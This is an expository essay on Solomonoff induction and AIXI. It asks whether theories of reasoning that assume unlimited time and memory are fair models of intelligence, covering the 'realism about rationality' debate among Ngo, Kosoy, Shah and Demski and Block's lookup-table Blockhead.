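# Description length and computing power: when a theory of reasoning with unlimited resources is a fair model of intelligence

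## A theory's length and its running cost

Solomonoff induction and AIXI are mathematical theories of ideal reasoning. Solomonoff induction, which Solomonoff (1964) set out in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, predicts how a string of data will continue by assigning a probability to each possible continuation. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised in the late 1990s, chooses the behaviour with the highest expected reward, using Solomonoff's method to predict the consequences. Each theory takes only a few lines to state, but no computer can run either, because both assume unlimited time and memory. Researchers disagree about what we can learn from such theories about reasoners with limited time and memory, such as people and trained neural networks.

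Much of the disagreement depends on two quantities. The description length of a thing is the number of bits in a program or statement that fully specifies it. The running cost of a program or theory is the time and memory needed to get an answer from it.

A short program can take a very long time to run, as factoring whole numbers shows. Trial division factors a number n by dividing it by 2, 3, 4 and so on up to the square root of n, stopping at the first divisor that leaves no remainder. (If n is not prime, it has a divisor no larger than its square root, since two larger ones would multiply to more than n.) The program takes a few lines of code and works for every number. But if n is 2,048 bits long, its square root can be close to 2^1024, which has 309 decimal digits, and in the worst case the program tries nearly every candidate below it. Adding two bits to n doubles the worst-case work.

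A table of stored answers, by contrast, is large but quick to use. A list of the smallest factor of every number below a billion has about a billion entries, and using it takes one look-up. A short program could print that table by running trial division on each number in turn, so the table also has a short description, and its entries are the stored results of computation already done. Cleverer factoring methods fall between the two extremes, with far more code than trial division and far fewer steps.

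Philosophers who write about simple theories mostly draw distinctions other than the one between a theory's length and the computation needed to use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* separates elegance, the number and conciseness of a theory's principles, from parsimony, the number of kinds of thing the theory posits. Keeping a theory elegant can make it less parsimonious. Astronomers kept their laws short by positing an unseen planet, Neptune, to explain the wobbles in other planets' orbits. Description length is related to elegance. The entry lists ease of use among the possible benefits of elegance, and elegant theories are often easier to use, but trial division is about as elegant as a method can be and is too slow to be useful for large numbers.

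### Measuring length

The length of a hypothesis depends on the language it is written in, so length means little without a fixed language. Theorists of computation fix the language by measuring programs for a universal machine, a computer that can run any program it receives as input, such as a laptop with unlimited memory. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the universal machine print x and halt, however long that program runs.

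Regular strings have low complexity. In *Machine Super Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis that Hutter supervised, Legg (2008) gives a one-line program that prints 1s forever and estimates that a program for the digits of π would be at least ten times as long. Even that program would be far shorter than a million digits of π. A million tosses of a fair coin, by contrast, almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list of results, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

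K does not depend on how long a program runs, but running time is why nobody can compute K in general. A very short program for x may run for so long before it prints anything that no one can tell it produces x. In practice, people compress the data and use the size of the compressed file as an estimate.

Any universal machine can imitate any other with the help of a translating program, so switching machines changes K(x) by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever x is. People disagree about how reassuring this is. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, a philosopher's critical survey of the theory, points out that the guarantee holds for two machines fixed beforehand. The difference per bit then shrinks toward zero as the string grows. But if someone picks the machines after seeing the string, they can make the difference as large as they like.

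### Solomonoff induction

The theory builds on Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of data. Each hypothesis starts with a probability, called its prior. The rule multiplies each prior by the probability that the hypothesis assigned to the observed data, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Legg works through an example with a coin that may have two heads, two tails, or one of each, and gives each possibility a prior of 1/3. The coin then lands heads four times in a row. The probability of this is 1 for a two-headed coin, 1/16 for a fair coin, and 0 for a two-tailed coin. After rescaling, the two-headed hypothesis has probability 16/17 and the fair one 1/17. The probability of heads on the fifth toss is the average of the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their current probabilities, so it is 16/17 plus half of 1/17, or 33/34.

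Someone had to choose those three hypotheses and their equal priors, and for most problems the choice is far less obvious. For example, the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7 could be the odd numbers, which would make the next term 9. The formula 2n − 1 + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4) produces the same four terms, but its next term is 33. Both rules fit the data equally well, so the data can't explain why nearly everyone prefers 9.

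Solomonoff's proposal was to settle the choice once for all problems. The hypotheses are all the programs that a universal machine can run, and each extra bit of length halves a program's prior weight. In modern notation the probability that a sequence begins with the string x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x,

where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. (The sum leaves out any program that merely adds bits to a shorter one that has already printed x.) One can picture the formula as an experiment. Toss a coin to write each bit of a program, and run what comes out. A particular 10-bit program turns up with probability 2^(−10), and M(x) is the chance that the output starts with x. The forecast that the next bit will be 1 is M(x1) divided by M(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1.

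Programs that contradict the data drop out of the sum and the others keep their weights, so nobody has to choose a single correct program. As Troiani and Murfet (2026) put it in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, a string is likely when it has many short explanations. The sum also works for data that involve chance. Troiani and Murfet distinguish programs that compute a definite output from samplers, which read further input as random bits and use them to generate data. The simplest sampler copies its remaining input to its output. If the copying instruction takes c bits, the sampler gives every string of n bits a weight of 2^(−c−n), which is the string's fair-coin probability multiplied by 2^(−c) for the length of the instruction. Longer samplers can imitate a biased coin or a whole statistical model.

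Solomonoff induction favours hypotheses with short programs, and the theory itself can be stated briefly. One could agree that it is sound to prefer short hypotheses and still doubt that a short theory of guessing is worth much when it requires unlimited computation. There are 2^100, or about 10^30, bit strings of length 100 to try as programs. Some programs never finish, and no computer can evaluate the full sum over programs exactly.

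A toy case makes the neglect of running cost plain. Suppose that just two programs fit the data so far.

| Program | Length | Steps to print the next bit | Next bit | Weight | Share of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 bits | a handful | 0 | 1/1,024 | 0.8 |
| Slow | 12 bits | 10^30 | 1 | 1/4,096 | 0.2 |

The fast program is two bits shorter, so it has four times the weight, and the formula gives 0 a probability of 0.8. The formula doesn't use the column of steps. A computer performing a billion billion steps a second would need about 32,000 years to compute the slow program's next output, but the probability would still be 0.8 if the slow program needed only ten steps.

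If the two lengths were exchanged, the formula would give 1 a probability of 0.8 because of a program that nobody could run to the end. A forecaster with a real computer could not even discover which bit that program predicts. The probabilities also depend on the choice of universal machine. On a machine that could express the slow program in 9 bits instead of 12, with the fast one still at 10, the probability of 0 would fall from 0.8 to one third.

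### AIXI

In Solomonoff's setting the forecasts have no effect on the data. An agent's actions do affect what it sees next, and AIXI covers this case. Time runs in cycles. In cycle k the agent takes an action aₖ, then receives an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ, which is a number; in chess it might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 the rest of the time. The agent's life ends at cycle m. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the choice of action in one line:

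aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The brackets after each max and Σ show what it ranges over, and argmax means "the action that makes what follows largest". The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum, which is Solomonoff's, covers every program q that could be the agent's environment and gives each the usual weight for its length. These are the programs that would respond to the actions a₁ to aₘ with exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ. The square bracket holds the total reward from now until the end. The alternating maxima and sums cover all possible futures, with each maximum corresponding to the agent taking its best action and each sum averaging over the environment's possible responses.

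Legg illustrates the formula with a game in which two coins are tossed and the player earns a dollar for correctly guessing how many land heads. A player who knows that the coins are fair should always guess one, which is right half the time, while zero and two are each right a quarter of the time. AIXI starts without knowing whether the coins are fair, so its sum includes every program that could be producing the results. After a long run of double heads, the programs that make heads common have most of the weight, and the best guess becomes two.

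Looking ahead requires computation beyond that needed to run the programs. With two possible actions and ten possible responses in each cycle, planning twenty cycles ahead means comparing 20^20 futures, about 10^26. Hutter accepts that AIXI is more a theory or formal definition than an algorithm. He claims that it is complete, in the sense that once the machine, the sets of actions and responses, and the length of life are fixed, the formula determines every action except when there are ties. Yudkowsky (2015), who writes on the risks of advanced AI, describes the recipe as one page of Python code plus unlimited computing power. He compares AIXI to the perfectly round rolling sphere used in physics teaching, which no one will ever encounter but which students need to understand before they can follow harder cases.

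### Four things that "a fair model of intelligence" can mean

People who call these theories models of intelligence make several different claims, and evidence for one may be no evidence for another.

The most modest claim is that the ideal supplies a standard for scoring reasoners. Forecasters can use log loss, a penalty equal to minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to what happened. In the two-program case, the ideal predictor loses 0.32 bits if 0 comes up and 2.32 bits if 1 does, while a forecaster who always answers fifty-fifty loses 1 bit either way. The forecaster's regret, its extra loss compared with the ideal, is 0.68 bits if 0 comes up and minus 1.32 bits if 1 does. A single lucky outcome can therefore make a forecaster look better than the ideal, so only the total over many predictions is informative. For agents, the standard can be the Legg–Hutter score, which *From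 AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes as expected reward over all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. AIXI gets the highest score by definition. A standard can be useful even if nobody meets it, but it must be possible to estimate the scores, and the ranking should not flip whenever someone changes the universal machine.

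A further claim is that real reasoners approach the ideal as their resources grow. This is true of some reasoners that can be built. One such reasoner caps the length of the programs and the number of steps each may take, computes the sum under those caps, and then repeats this with higher caps. The ideal is the limit as the caps go to infinity. Genewein and colleagues note that such algorithms exist for AIXI and improve with more computing power, but that the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for each equal gain in intelligence. The approach to the ideal can also be uneven, as in the toy case. With a cap of a million steps, only the fast program contributes to the sum, so 0 gets probability 1. That probability is still 1 with a cap of 10^29 steps, and drops to 0.8 only when the cap reaches 10^30.

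Sterkenburg objects more radically that, for any computable prediction method, one can choose a universal machine and a set of caps that make the method count as an approximation to Solomonoff induction. Describing the progress of machine learning as an approach to the ideal is then uninformative, because any other history would have fit the description equally well. This seems right about the loose version of the claim. The objection doesn't apply to a version that specifies the machine in advance and gives a rate at which the gap to the ideal should close, because that version could turn out false.

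Some researchers instead mean that the theory describes how actual reasoners work. On this view, a brain or a trained network considers many hypotheses and trusts each one less the longer its program. Genewein and colleagues lean this way when they suggest that training a large model to minimise log loss on internet text can be viewed as universal compression under limited resources. Here too the code must be chosen first, because every predictor treats some strings as more probable than others, and there is always a code that makes those strings the short ones. Sterkenburg therefore sees little in the bare finding that a system is biased towards simplicity. A case where the shorter program is also the slower one would be more telling. A reasoner that trusted the faster program more in that case would not be doing what the formula describes, however well it predicted elsewhere.

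The final claim, about design, is that engineers should start from the unlimited solution and cut it down until it runs. Hutter recommends this approach, citing as precedent game-playing programs that trim an exhaustive search with rules of thumb. Legg, a supporter of the theory, reported in 2008 that no attempt to scale the ideas down had yet produced a practical algorithm that the mainstream of the field had adopted. Eighteen years later, Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, still call practical algorithms that scale elusive. They suggest a comparison with thermodynamics, which does not immediately yield a recipe for a modern combustion engine. The comparison supports the theory more as a standard than as a blueprint, since thermodynamics does give the highest efficiency that any heat engine could reach. In Sterkenburg's view, the advice to approximate Solomonoff induction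 amounts to little more than advice to include as many hypotheses as possible, and designers would do better to think hard about which assumptions to build into a learning method.

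## The argument that intelligence has a simple theory

Many people who admire Solomonoff induction and AIXI also believe that intelligence in general has a short theory. In September 2018 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo called this outlook "realism about rationality" in an essay of that title, and explained why he doubted it. The replies went on for years. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment theory, gave the most developed case for a short theory. Other commenters doubted that such a theory exists, or that anyone could build much on it. According to *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page about the debate, the participants also disagree about what the central question is.

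### Momentum and fitness

Ngo compared intelligence with two other useful quantities, momentum and evolutionary fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity, so two measurements give its value for a car or a planet. Physicists can also prove things about it, such as that a collision leaves the total unchanged. Evolutionary fitness is roughly the number of descendants an organism can expect to leave. Biology makes little sense without it, but no biologist can write a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of more basic traits, because it depends on the whole body, the genes and the surroundings. A realist in Ngo's sense expects intelligence to be like momentum. Ngo expected it to be more like fitness, partly because human brains, animal brains and artificial neural networks are all messy.

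Kosoy replied that fitness can be described well mathematically. Suppose that in each generation one strain of bacteria leaves 1.1 descendants for every one that a rival strain leaves. If they start out equal in number, the fitter strain outnumbers the other by 1.1^50, or about 117 to 1, after fifty generations. We can calculate this without knowing the bacteria's chemistry, but we need to know the 1.1, which is usually found by counting bacteria.

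Ngo's complaint was about that input. He said anyone can define fitness by counting descendants, just as anyone can define intelligence as average performance on a broad set of tasks, as the Legg–Hutter score does. He wanted a model of how intelligence works, not just a way of measuring it. Mathematical models of evolution are true, he added, but they don't help you build better birds. Kosoy answered that they might help you build better evolutions, and that birds were a confusing example because they are an existing, badly organised design. People who design cars from scratch rely heavily on mechanics, chemistry and thermodynamics. If they used only trial and error, they might sell a car that explodes too rarely for testing to reveal the problem.

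### Kosoy's argument

Kosoy made her positive case in two long comments. Put together, it goes roughly like this:

1. A theory of some subject can't be expected to be simpler than a specification of what the subject is.
2. Specifications get longer as we zoom in on particular cases, so theories of particular things contain more detail than theories of general ones.
3. Fundamental physics requires hardly any zooming in, and it has short, elegant theories.
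4. Rationality is at least as fundamental as physics, because the rules for forming correct beliefs are what allow anyone to find the correct physics.
5. So rationality should have a short theory too, even if every actual mind is complicated.

Her example of zooming in is the coastline of Africa. Nobody expects a simple equation for it, because Africa is one arbitrary continent among all those in the universe. But we can expect a fairly simple account of which shapes continents can have and which are likely. On this view, a human brain is like Africa. Its details come from evolutionary accidents and the limits of biological hardware, so a theory of minds in general can leave them out.

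Kosoy pictured the science of intelligence as a tower. Its foundation includes Solomonoff induction, AIXI and some facts about limited computing. One of these is "polynomial time", a running time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. She included it because what counts as polynomial time is the same on nearly every ordinary kind of computer. Exact step counts depend on the machine, so they belong on a higher floor, along with details of the agent's hardware, sensors, goals and surroundings. If she is right, the messiness of brains and neural networks is what one would expect on the upper floors, and it is little evidence about the foundation.

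The problem with the argument is that it uses "fundamental" in two senses. Physics is fundamental in the sense that everything is made of what it describes, and that its subject takes little information to specify. Rationality is fundamental in the sense that people need it to discover physics. One commenter pointed out that both can be true at once. Needing a tool to study something doesn't make the tool simple. Ngo's example was tic-tac-toe, which we can analyse completely with mathematics, though mathematics is far more complex than the game.

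Kosoy has a better argument for her conclusion that doesn't need the comparison with physics. A theory of all possible minds has a subject that takes few words to specify, so the theory doesn't have to be long. This correctly removes a reason to expect a long theory, but it doesn't show that a short one exists. Some subjects are easy to specify and have no short theory of the kind one would like. For example, "Which programs eventually stop?" is a four-word question, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program of any length answers it correctly in every case.

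Historical analogies can support either side. The commenter Villiam imagined two groups of early astronomers. One insists that planets move in circles because the rule must be simple, and the other says that nature is too complicated for any rule. The first group is wrong about the circles, but the people who eventually work out the orbits continue its search for a rule. Ngo agreed about planets, but asked what would happen if the two groups studied what makes people happy or what makes start-up companies succeed. He argued that the second group could then make steady progress by experimenting, while the first wrote increasingly elegant equations based on unjustified simplifications.

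The same argument came up again in replies to Altair (2025), *Agent foundations*, an essay that compares the author's field, the mathematics of agents, to early computer science. One critic replied that computation may be a rare case of an everyday idea with a neat formal theory, since we hear about the elegant mathematics that turned out to describe the world and seldom about the far larger amount that didn't. Another reader answered that most experiments also come to nothing, and that information theory, Turing machines and much of relativity began with somebody thinking from first principles. It is hard to estimate a success rate from such lists. People are also more willing to call a subject fundamental once it has a short theory, so the record overstates how often fundamental subjects have one.

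### What Occam's razor counts

Ngo refused to count AIXI as evidence for the realists, even though it is a theory of intelligence that fits on one line and so seems to support their view. He set aside "brute force approaches like AIXI" for the same reason that he didn't consider physics "a simple yet powerful description of biology".

Quantum mechanics shows what he meant. Its basic law, the Schrödinger equation, is

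iħ dψ/dt = Hψ

where ψ is the state of a system, H describes the energies of its parts and their interactions, i is the square root of −1 and ħ is a constant of nature. Take 300 particles, each with two possible states, that interact in pairs. There are 44,850 pairs, so H fits in a modest computer file. But ψ has a separate number for every combination of the particles' states, and there are 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Direct, exact simulation of 300 particles is therefore out of the question, and a sparrow has vastly more than 300.

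In a sense, then, physics describes sparrows. Every atom in the bird obeys the equation. But no biologist could start from the equation and calculate when the bird will migrate. AIXI's formula likewise determines a move in every chess position, and nobody can calculate the move from the formula. Ngo was asking for a theory that is short and also gives answers at a cost somebody can pay. (Blockhead, a philosopher's imaginary machine that converses by looking up stored replies, fails in the opposite way, with quick answers and an impossibly long description.)

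Kosoy accepted that physics is not enough to describe biology, but pointed out how much it helps. It is hard to imagine modern chemistry without quantum mechanics, or molecular biology without chemistry and thermodynamics. That help came through approximations and intermediate theories, which took a lot of work to find. The comparison suggests that AIXI could be useful in the same indirect way if someone found the intermediate theories.

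Physicists do not penalize a theory for being hard to simulate. A row of 300 coins takes only 300 bits to describe, so a physicist who penalized theories for the computation they require would have had a strong reason to keep treating particles like coins, and would have been wrong about atoms. When physicists apply Occam's razor, they prefer theories that can be stated briefly.

The dispute over the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics depends on this way of counting. Suppose a detector measures a particle that has an even chance of being "up" or "down". If the Schrödinger equation is the only law involved, the detector and the person reading it end up in a combination of two states, one in which she saw "up" and one in which she saw "down". Many-worlds theorists say that both outcomes happen, in separate branches of the world. Collapse theorists add a rule that one of the two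 possibilities disappears at random on measurement. After 300 such measurements, the many-worlds theory has 2^300 branches, each with a different record of results, which critics call extravagant. Defenders, including Yudkowsky, reply that Occam's razor applies to laws, and that many-worlds is what remains when you delete the collapse rule. If the rule takes 20 bits to state, deleting it makes the theory about a million times more probable on Solomonoff's weighting, all else being equal.

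Everything else may not be equal, because Solomonoff's formula scores programs by whether they print the data that one observer sees. A many-worlds program that generates all the branches must also specify which branch to print, which takes 300 bits for 300 even-chance results. A collapse program uses 300 random bits to choose the results, so neither program has an advantage there. Which one is shorter then depends on whether the collapse rule is longer than the extra instructions for finding a branch, and one can't tell without writing out both programs. In either case, the formula doesn't give a program less weight for being slow.

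This accounting seems right for physics because particles behave as they do whether or not anybody can simulate them. A reasoner, though, has to carry out its own reasoning. The number of steps a method of thinking takes is therefore a property of the method itself, and nobody will ever use a method that takes 2^300 steps.

An older online discussion of many-worlds confused description length with running time. One participant said that we prefer the simpler of two equivalent theories because it lets us think more clearly. Another objected that we should then rank theories by running time, which often gives the opposite order from length. A third suggested that the right measure depends on what we use the theory for. When we run a theory to get a forecast, its speed matters and its length hardly does. But speed has no bearing on how likely the theory is to be true, while length may.

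That suggestion works well for theories of intelligence. If AIXI is a definition of ideal behaviour, we can fairly judge it by its statement, as we judge a law of physics. If it is supposed to describe how people or computers think, or how they should, then ignoring the computation it requires leaves out part of the subject. Kosoy included polynomial time in her own foundation, which partly fills this gap, and AIXI alone would not satisfy her.

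### Algorithms that get longer as they get better

Kosoy had the most trouble with an objection from a commenter who had once agreed with her. He wrote, "Algorithms don't get simpler as they get better," and gave matrix multiplication as an example.

A matrix is a grid of numbers. The method taught in schools for multiplying two n-by-n matrices computes n² entries with n multiplications each, so it takes n³ multiplications in all. The program is three short loops. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, though it needs more additions. It also works when the four entries are themselves matrices, so you can repeatedly divide a large matrix into quarters and save an eighth of the multiplications each time. With his method, the number of multiplications grows as n^2.81. For matrices with 1,024 rows, the school method takes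 about 1.07 billion multiplications and Strassen's takes 282 million.

| Method | Growth in the number of steps | What the program is like |
|---|---|---|
| School method | n³ | three nested loops |
| Strassen, 1969 | about n^2.81 | a page or so, with seven special products |
| Best proved by 2024 | about n^2.37 | very intricate, and useless at practical sizes |

Mathematicians have since lowered the exponent many times, to just under 2.372 by 2024, but the later methods have such large overheads that nobody uses them in practice.

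This example is a stronger objection to Kosoy's argument than the messiness of brains. Matrix multiplication can be specified in one sentence, and it has no evolutionary accidents in it and isn't a zoomed-in subject like the coastline of Africa. The complication comes from wanting the answer quickly. Kosoy's argument therefore left out a source of detail that any reasoner with limited time will run into. The commenter thought that the same was true of AI. He said that Bayesian reasoning is a small piece that many problems share, but that each problem has further structure to exploit, and that people got further with recognising handwriting and playing board games by starting from that structure.

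Kosoy replied that matrix multiplication probably fits one of two cases. In the first, there is a method simple enough for people to find that gets as close as you like to the best possible exponent, which most experts expect to be 2, and a proof that nothing does better. In the second, the methods get longer without limit as they approach the best exponent, there is no feasible way to find the next one, and people should be able to prove this. In either case, she said, we would understand the problem in the sense in which she expects to understand intelligence. She also noted that the school method is already a simple polynomial-time method, is good enough for most purposes, and has none of the astronomical overhead of Levin search, a general way of trying out all programs.

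She thought that intelligence, too, might have either a fairly simple and effective algorithm or a series of ever longer and more powerful algorithms that take a great deal of computation to find. In both cases, she wrote, there should be a theory that defines intelligence and predicts how it depends on "description complexity and computational complexity", meaning a program's length and the computing resources it needs to run.

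This is much more than AIXI provides, and it is also a different kind of thing. A short theory of how ability depends on a program's length and the computing power it uses could be true even if every capable mind needed an enormous program, and it might explain why. Kosoy's claim would then be correct, but the theory would not provide a design for a mind.

Kosoy's reply depends on the facts having proofs that people can find. The commenter thought they might not, because machine learning can produce a program that works well but is long and hard to prove anything about. He suspected that some complicated things are intractable in this way. Kosoy attributed the lack of theorems about deep learning to the youth of the field, noting that people built cannons before Newton's mechanics and engines before thermodynamics. Both Kosoy and the commenter were guessing about theorems that nobody had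 yet proved or ruled out.

The example also doesn't match the claim. The exponents 3, 2.81 and 2.37 all count as polynomial time, so on the ground floor of Kosoy's tower the three methods are equally good and the three loops are the simplest. The objection therefore doesn't refute her claim about the foundation, but it does show that the foundation leaves out differences that matter a great deal to engineers, such as the one between n³ and n^2.81 when n is large.

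*Glass box learners want to be black box*, an essay from 2025, takes a position between the two. It argues that a short program for intelligence probably exists, but that the program would learn and modify itself until the result looked like noise to anyone reading it. The essay cites a theorem by Legg that a computable predictor able to learn all sequences up to a given complexity must itself be about that complex. It also cites Manuel Blum's speed-up theorem, which shows that some problems have no fastest program, because any program that solves them can be replaced by a much faster one. Blum constructed these problems to prove the theorem, so they may have little bearing on thinking, but they show that not every well-defined task has a best method.

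A reader of the essay gave a more everyday reason to expect long programs. He asked where an elegant AI would keep the fact that tyres are usually black. The world contains a lot of detail, and a mind that understands the world has to store some of it. If a programmer writes in every such fact, the program becomes enormous. If the AI learns them, the learning program can be short, but this was already true of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, and the trained model was still very hard to understand.

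### Building on an imprecise theory

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, cared less about whether a theory of rationality exists than about how much anyone could build on it. He was thinking of the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California organisation that studied idealised agents in the hope of making advanced AI safe.

Shah observed that engineers build complicated things in layers. Someone who writes "x + y" in Python can rely on getting the sum without thinking about how the circuits add. This is why people can build a search engine on top of logic gates, although nobody could explain a search engine by talking only about gates. Layering works because each layer does almost exactly what the layer above needs. An imprecise theory can still support conclusions about things close to it. For instance, doctors can conclude from the theory of evolution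 that overusing antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria. But errors add up as conclusions get further from the theory. If each layer does what is expected nine times in ten, and the failures are independent, a stack of ten layers works about 35% of the time.

*Something like realism about rationality* sets out Shah's argument in three premises. The first is that it is very hard to use a relatively imprecise theory to build things two or more levels above it. The second is that real general-purpose AI systems are at least two levels above the kind of theories MIRI works on. The third is that those theories will always be relatively imprecise. Shah held all of this with weak confidence.

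Daniel Filan, who also works on AI safety, thought that people often build on imprecise theories. His examples were management advice, which makes companies more productive, and the founders of the United States, who designed a government around a theory of liberty that was far from exact. Shah replied that these were cases of building one level above the theory. Filan then pointed out that a good design can tolerate faults in the levels below it. A computer can keep working when some of its transistors fail, and an economist can predict a market fairly well although individual buyers make mistakes. This seems to mean that the 35% figure is too pessimistic for any stack whose designers know roughly how often each layer fails. Shah agreed that reliable error bars would help, but doubted that a theory of rationality would come with useful ones.

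Abram Demski, who worked at MIRI, surprised the others by saying that he too expected rationality to be more like fitness than like momentum. He didn't think this mattered much. Biologists can't write down an organism's fitness function, but they would be far worse off without the theory of evolution. They have even built on the idea of fitness with the theory of kin selection, which says that a gene for helping relatives can spread when the relative's gain in fitness, multiplied by how closely the two are related, exceeds the helper's loss. Demski thought that somebody who studies many kinds of intelligent behaviour should want to find the theory that plays the part of evolution, whether or not it is exact.

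Demski also noted that an exact model of agency might mean either knowing how to build an agent from the ground up or being able to predict, in broad terms, what an agent will do before running it. He expected precision only about how to build one, since no one can be sure what a learning system will learn in a complicated environment. AIXI provides neither, because nobody can build it and its formula takes too much computation to use for prediction. But the distinction allows for a theory that gives exact instructions for building an agent and only rough predictions of its behavior. Shah's worry would still apply if engineers kept building AI by other methods, because the theory's assumptions would then have to be true of systems that nobody had designed to fit them.

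### Intelligence in the limit

In 2020, after reading Demski's criticism, Ngo split his original idea into two questions. The first is how lawlike the best description of working intelligence will be. The second, for which he kept the name "realism about rationality", is whether intelligence is well defined in the limit as it approaches perfection. He meant well defined according to the best understanding anyone will ever reach, so present confusion doesn't settle the question.

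Fitness again shows why the limit might be a problem. One rabbit can be fitter than another, but it is not clear what a perfectly fit rabbit would be. If it lived for ever and had infinitely many young, it would have so little in common with real rabbits that a biologist would learn very little from thinking about it. Ngo said we can similarly agree that one person is more intelligent than another without agreeing that perfect intelligence exists. Some limits have been informative, as when Einstein imagined what would happen at extreme speeds, but Ngo suspected that concepts we can't formalise tend to become incoherent when taken to such extremes.

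AIXI partly answers his question. For any given universal machine, the formula defines a best agent, so the limit is coherent, but it isn't unique because a different machine can give a different best agent. Demski objected to the emphasis on limits for a different reason. He described logical induction, a MIRI method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them, as a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power improves. He admitted that the researchers had started from an ideal and tried to make it more realistic.

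In a 2025 comment on Altair's essay, Ngo wrote that his position had moved "dramatically" and that he now endorsed something very close to the view he had criticised. He even thought people should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. Someone could accept all of this and still think a limited reasoner would be unwise to copy an unlimited one. In Ngo's 2020 dialogue *Against strong bayesianism*, one speaker wonders whether to consider as many far-fetched hypotheses as possible, to be more like an ideal Bayesian. The other tells him not to bother, because the ideal Bayesian has infinite computing power and he doesn't.

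## Whether an unlimited reasoner is a guide for a limited one

Strong Bayesianism, as Ngo uses the term, is the view that an ideal Bayesian sets the standard for all good reasoning, including reasoning by people and computers that can't carry out the ideal calculation. Yudkowsky has defended a version of it. He accepts that people can't always compute the best answer, but he thinks Bayesian probability theory will explain the successes and failures of whatever they do instead. In *Against strong bayesianism*, Ngo objects that the ideal Bayesian doesn't really reason, and that people who tried to be more like it would often do worse.

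### A machine that looks everything up

Ngo's first objection starts from Blockhead, an imaginary machine that Block (1981) described in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* to show that sensible behaviour doesn't prove intelligence. Its programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour and keep the ones in which one party always responds sensibly. At each turn, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with everything typed so far, picks one at random and types its next line. It could chat about anything, but Block said that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever remark in advance.

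Block supposed that there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains about a hundred of them, so the list would contain 10^1500 conversations. He didn't think the length mattered, because his argument only required the machine to be logically possible.

Ngo's Blockhead stores the best action for every series of observations that takes less than a million years to receive. For a million years it behaves exactly like a perfect agent, yet nobody would study it to find out how advanced AI works. Ngo thinks the ideal Bayesian is uninformative for much the same reason. He describes running all of Solomonoff's programs as "simulating every logically possible universe" and doesn't count it as thinking. (One commenter replied that when he simulates future worlds, it certainly feels like thinking to him.)

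Blockhead and Solomonoff induction are opposites in length and in how much computation they need. Blockhead needs more memory than the universe could hold, but it can answer by following one branch of a stored tree. Solomonoff induction takes a few lines to write down, but its calculation never ends.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses a similar table in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). He allows 10^20 bits for a conversation, far more than people exchange before deciding that somebody is conscious. Although the table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, it is still finite, so some program can hold the conversation. Anyone who thinks that no computer could talk like a person therefore has to make a claim about time, memory or program length.

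Aaronson also describes a reply to John Searle, a philosopher who argued that a program could converse perfectly without understanding anything. Searle's critics agreed that a giant table would understand nothing, but they argued that if a compact, fast program conversed just as well, we would have to explain how, and the explanation would involve abstract concepts, learning and reasoning. Aaronson finds this reply extremely interesting but doesn't commit himself to it.

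The reply suggests that Ngo's analogy is right in one respect, since neither Blockhead nor Solomonoff induction shows how a limited reasoner works. Blockhead has unlimited memory, so it can store every answer, and Solomonoff induction has unlimited time, so it can try every hypothesis. A reasoner short of both memory and time has to find patterns and reuse them, which is a large part of what people mean by thinking.

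The analogy is weaker as an argument that we can learn nothing from the ideal. Ngo's table lists the best actions but not what makes them best. We can learn that from AIXI's formula, at least once someone has chosen a universal machine.

Blockhead also needs little computation only if we ignore the work of filling its table. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, pointed out that nobody would have to think up the entries, because if scientists had a computer model of a mind, automatic rules could convert it into a table of its replies. McDermott concluded that we can't assume the table is unintelligent, since it might be an optimised version of an intelligent program. Such a table would also have a fairly short description, consisting of the model and an instruction to run it on every possible conversation. Filling the table would still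 take an astronomical amount of computation, but this would happen before the conversation started.

Block considered making the amount of computation a machine uses part of the definition of intelligence. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, had written that the task of intelligence is to avert an exponential explosion of search. On this view, a machine is intelligent if it responds sensibly without such an explosion. Block objected that if intelligent beings must avoid explosive methods entirely, people may not qualify, since our brains may use methods that only work because the problems we meet are short enough. But if they only need to postpone the explosion, a trimmed-down Blockhead may qualify. Block also described a machine that needs a huge amount of computation, because it works out your replies by calculating the path of every elementary particle in your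 body. He thought this machine was arguably unintelligent too, and it is much closer than Blockhead to Ngo's picture of the ideal Bayesian.

### What an unlimited reasoner never has to find out

An ideal Bayesian is certain of everything that follows logically from what it knows, a property philosophers call logical omniscience. People lack this property, as Aaronson illustrates with an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Most people can check that 43 × 37 = 1,591, for instance by working out (40 + 3)(40 − 3) = 1,600 − 9. But they may be stuck when asked for the prime factors of 1,591, although both questions are about the same fact.

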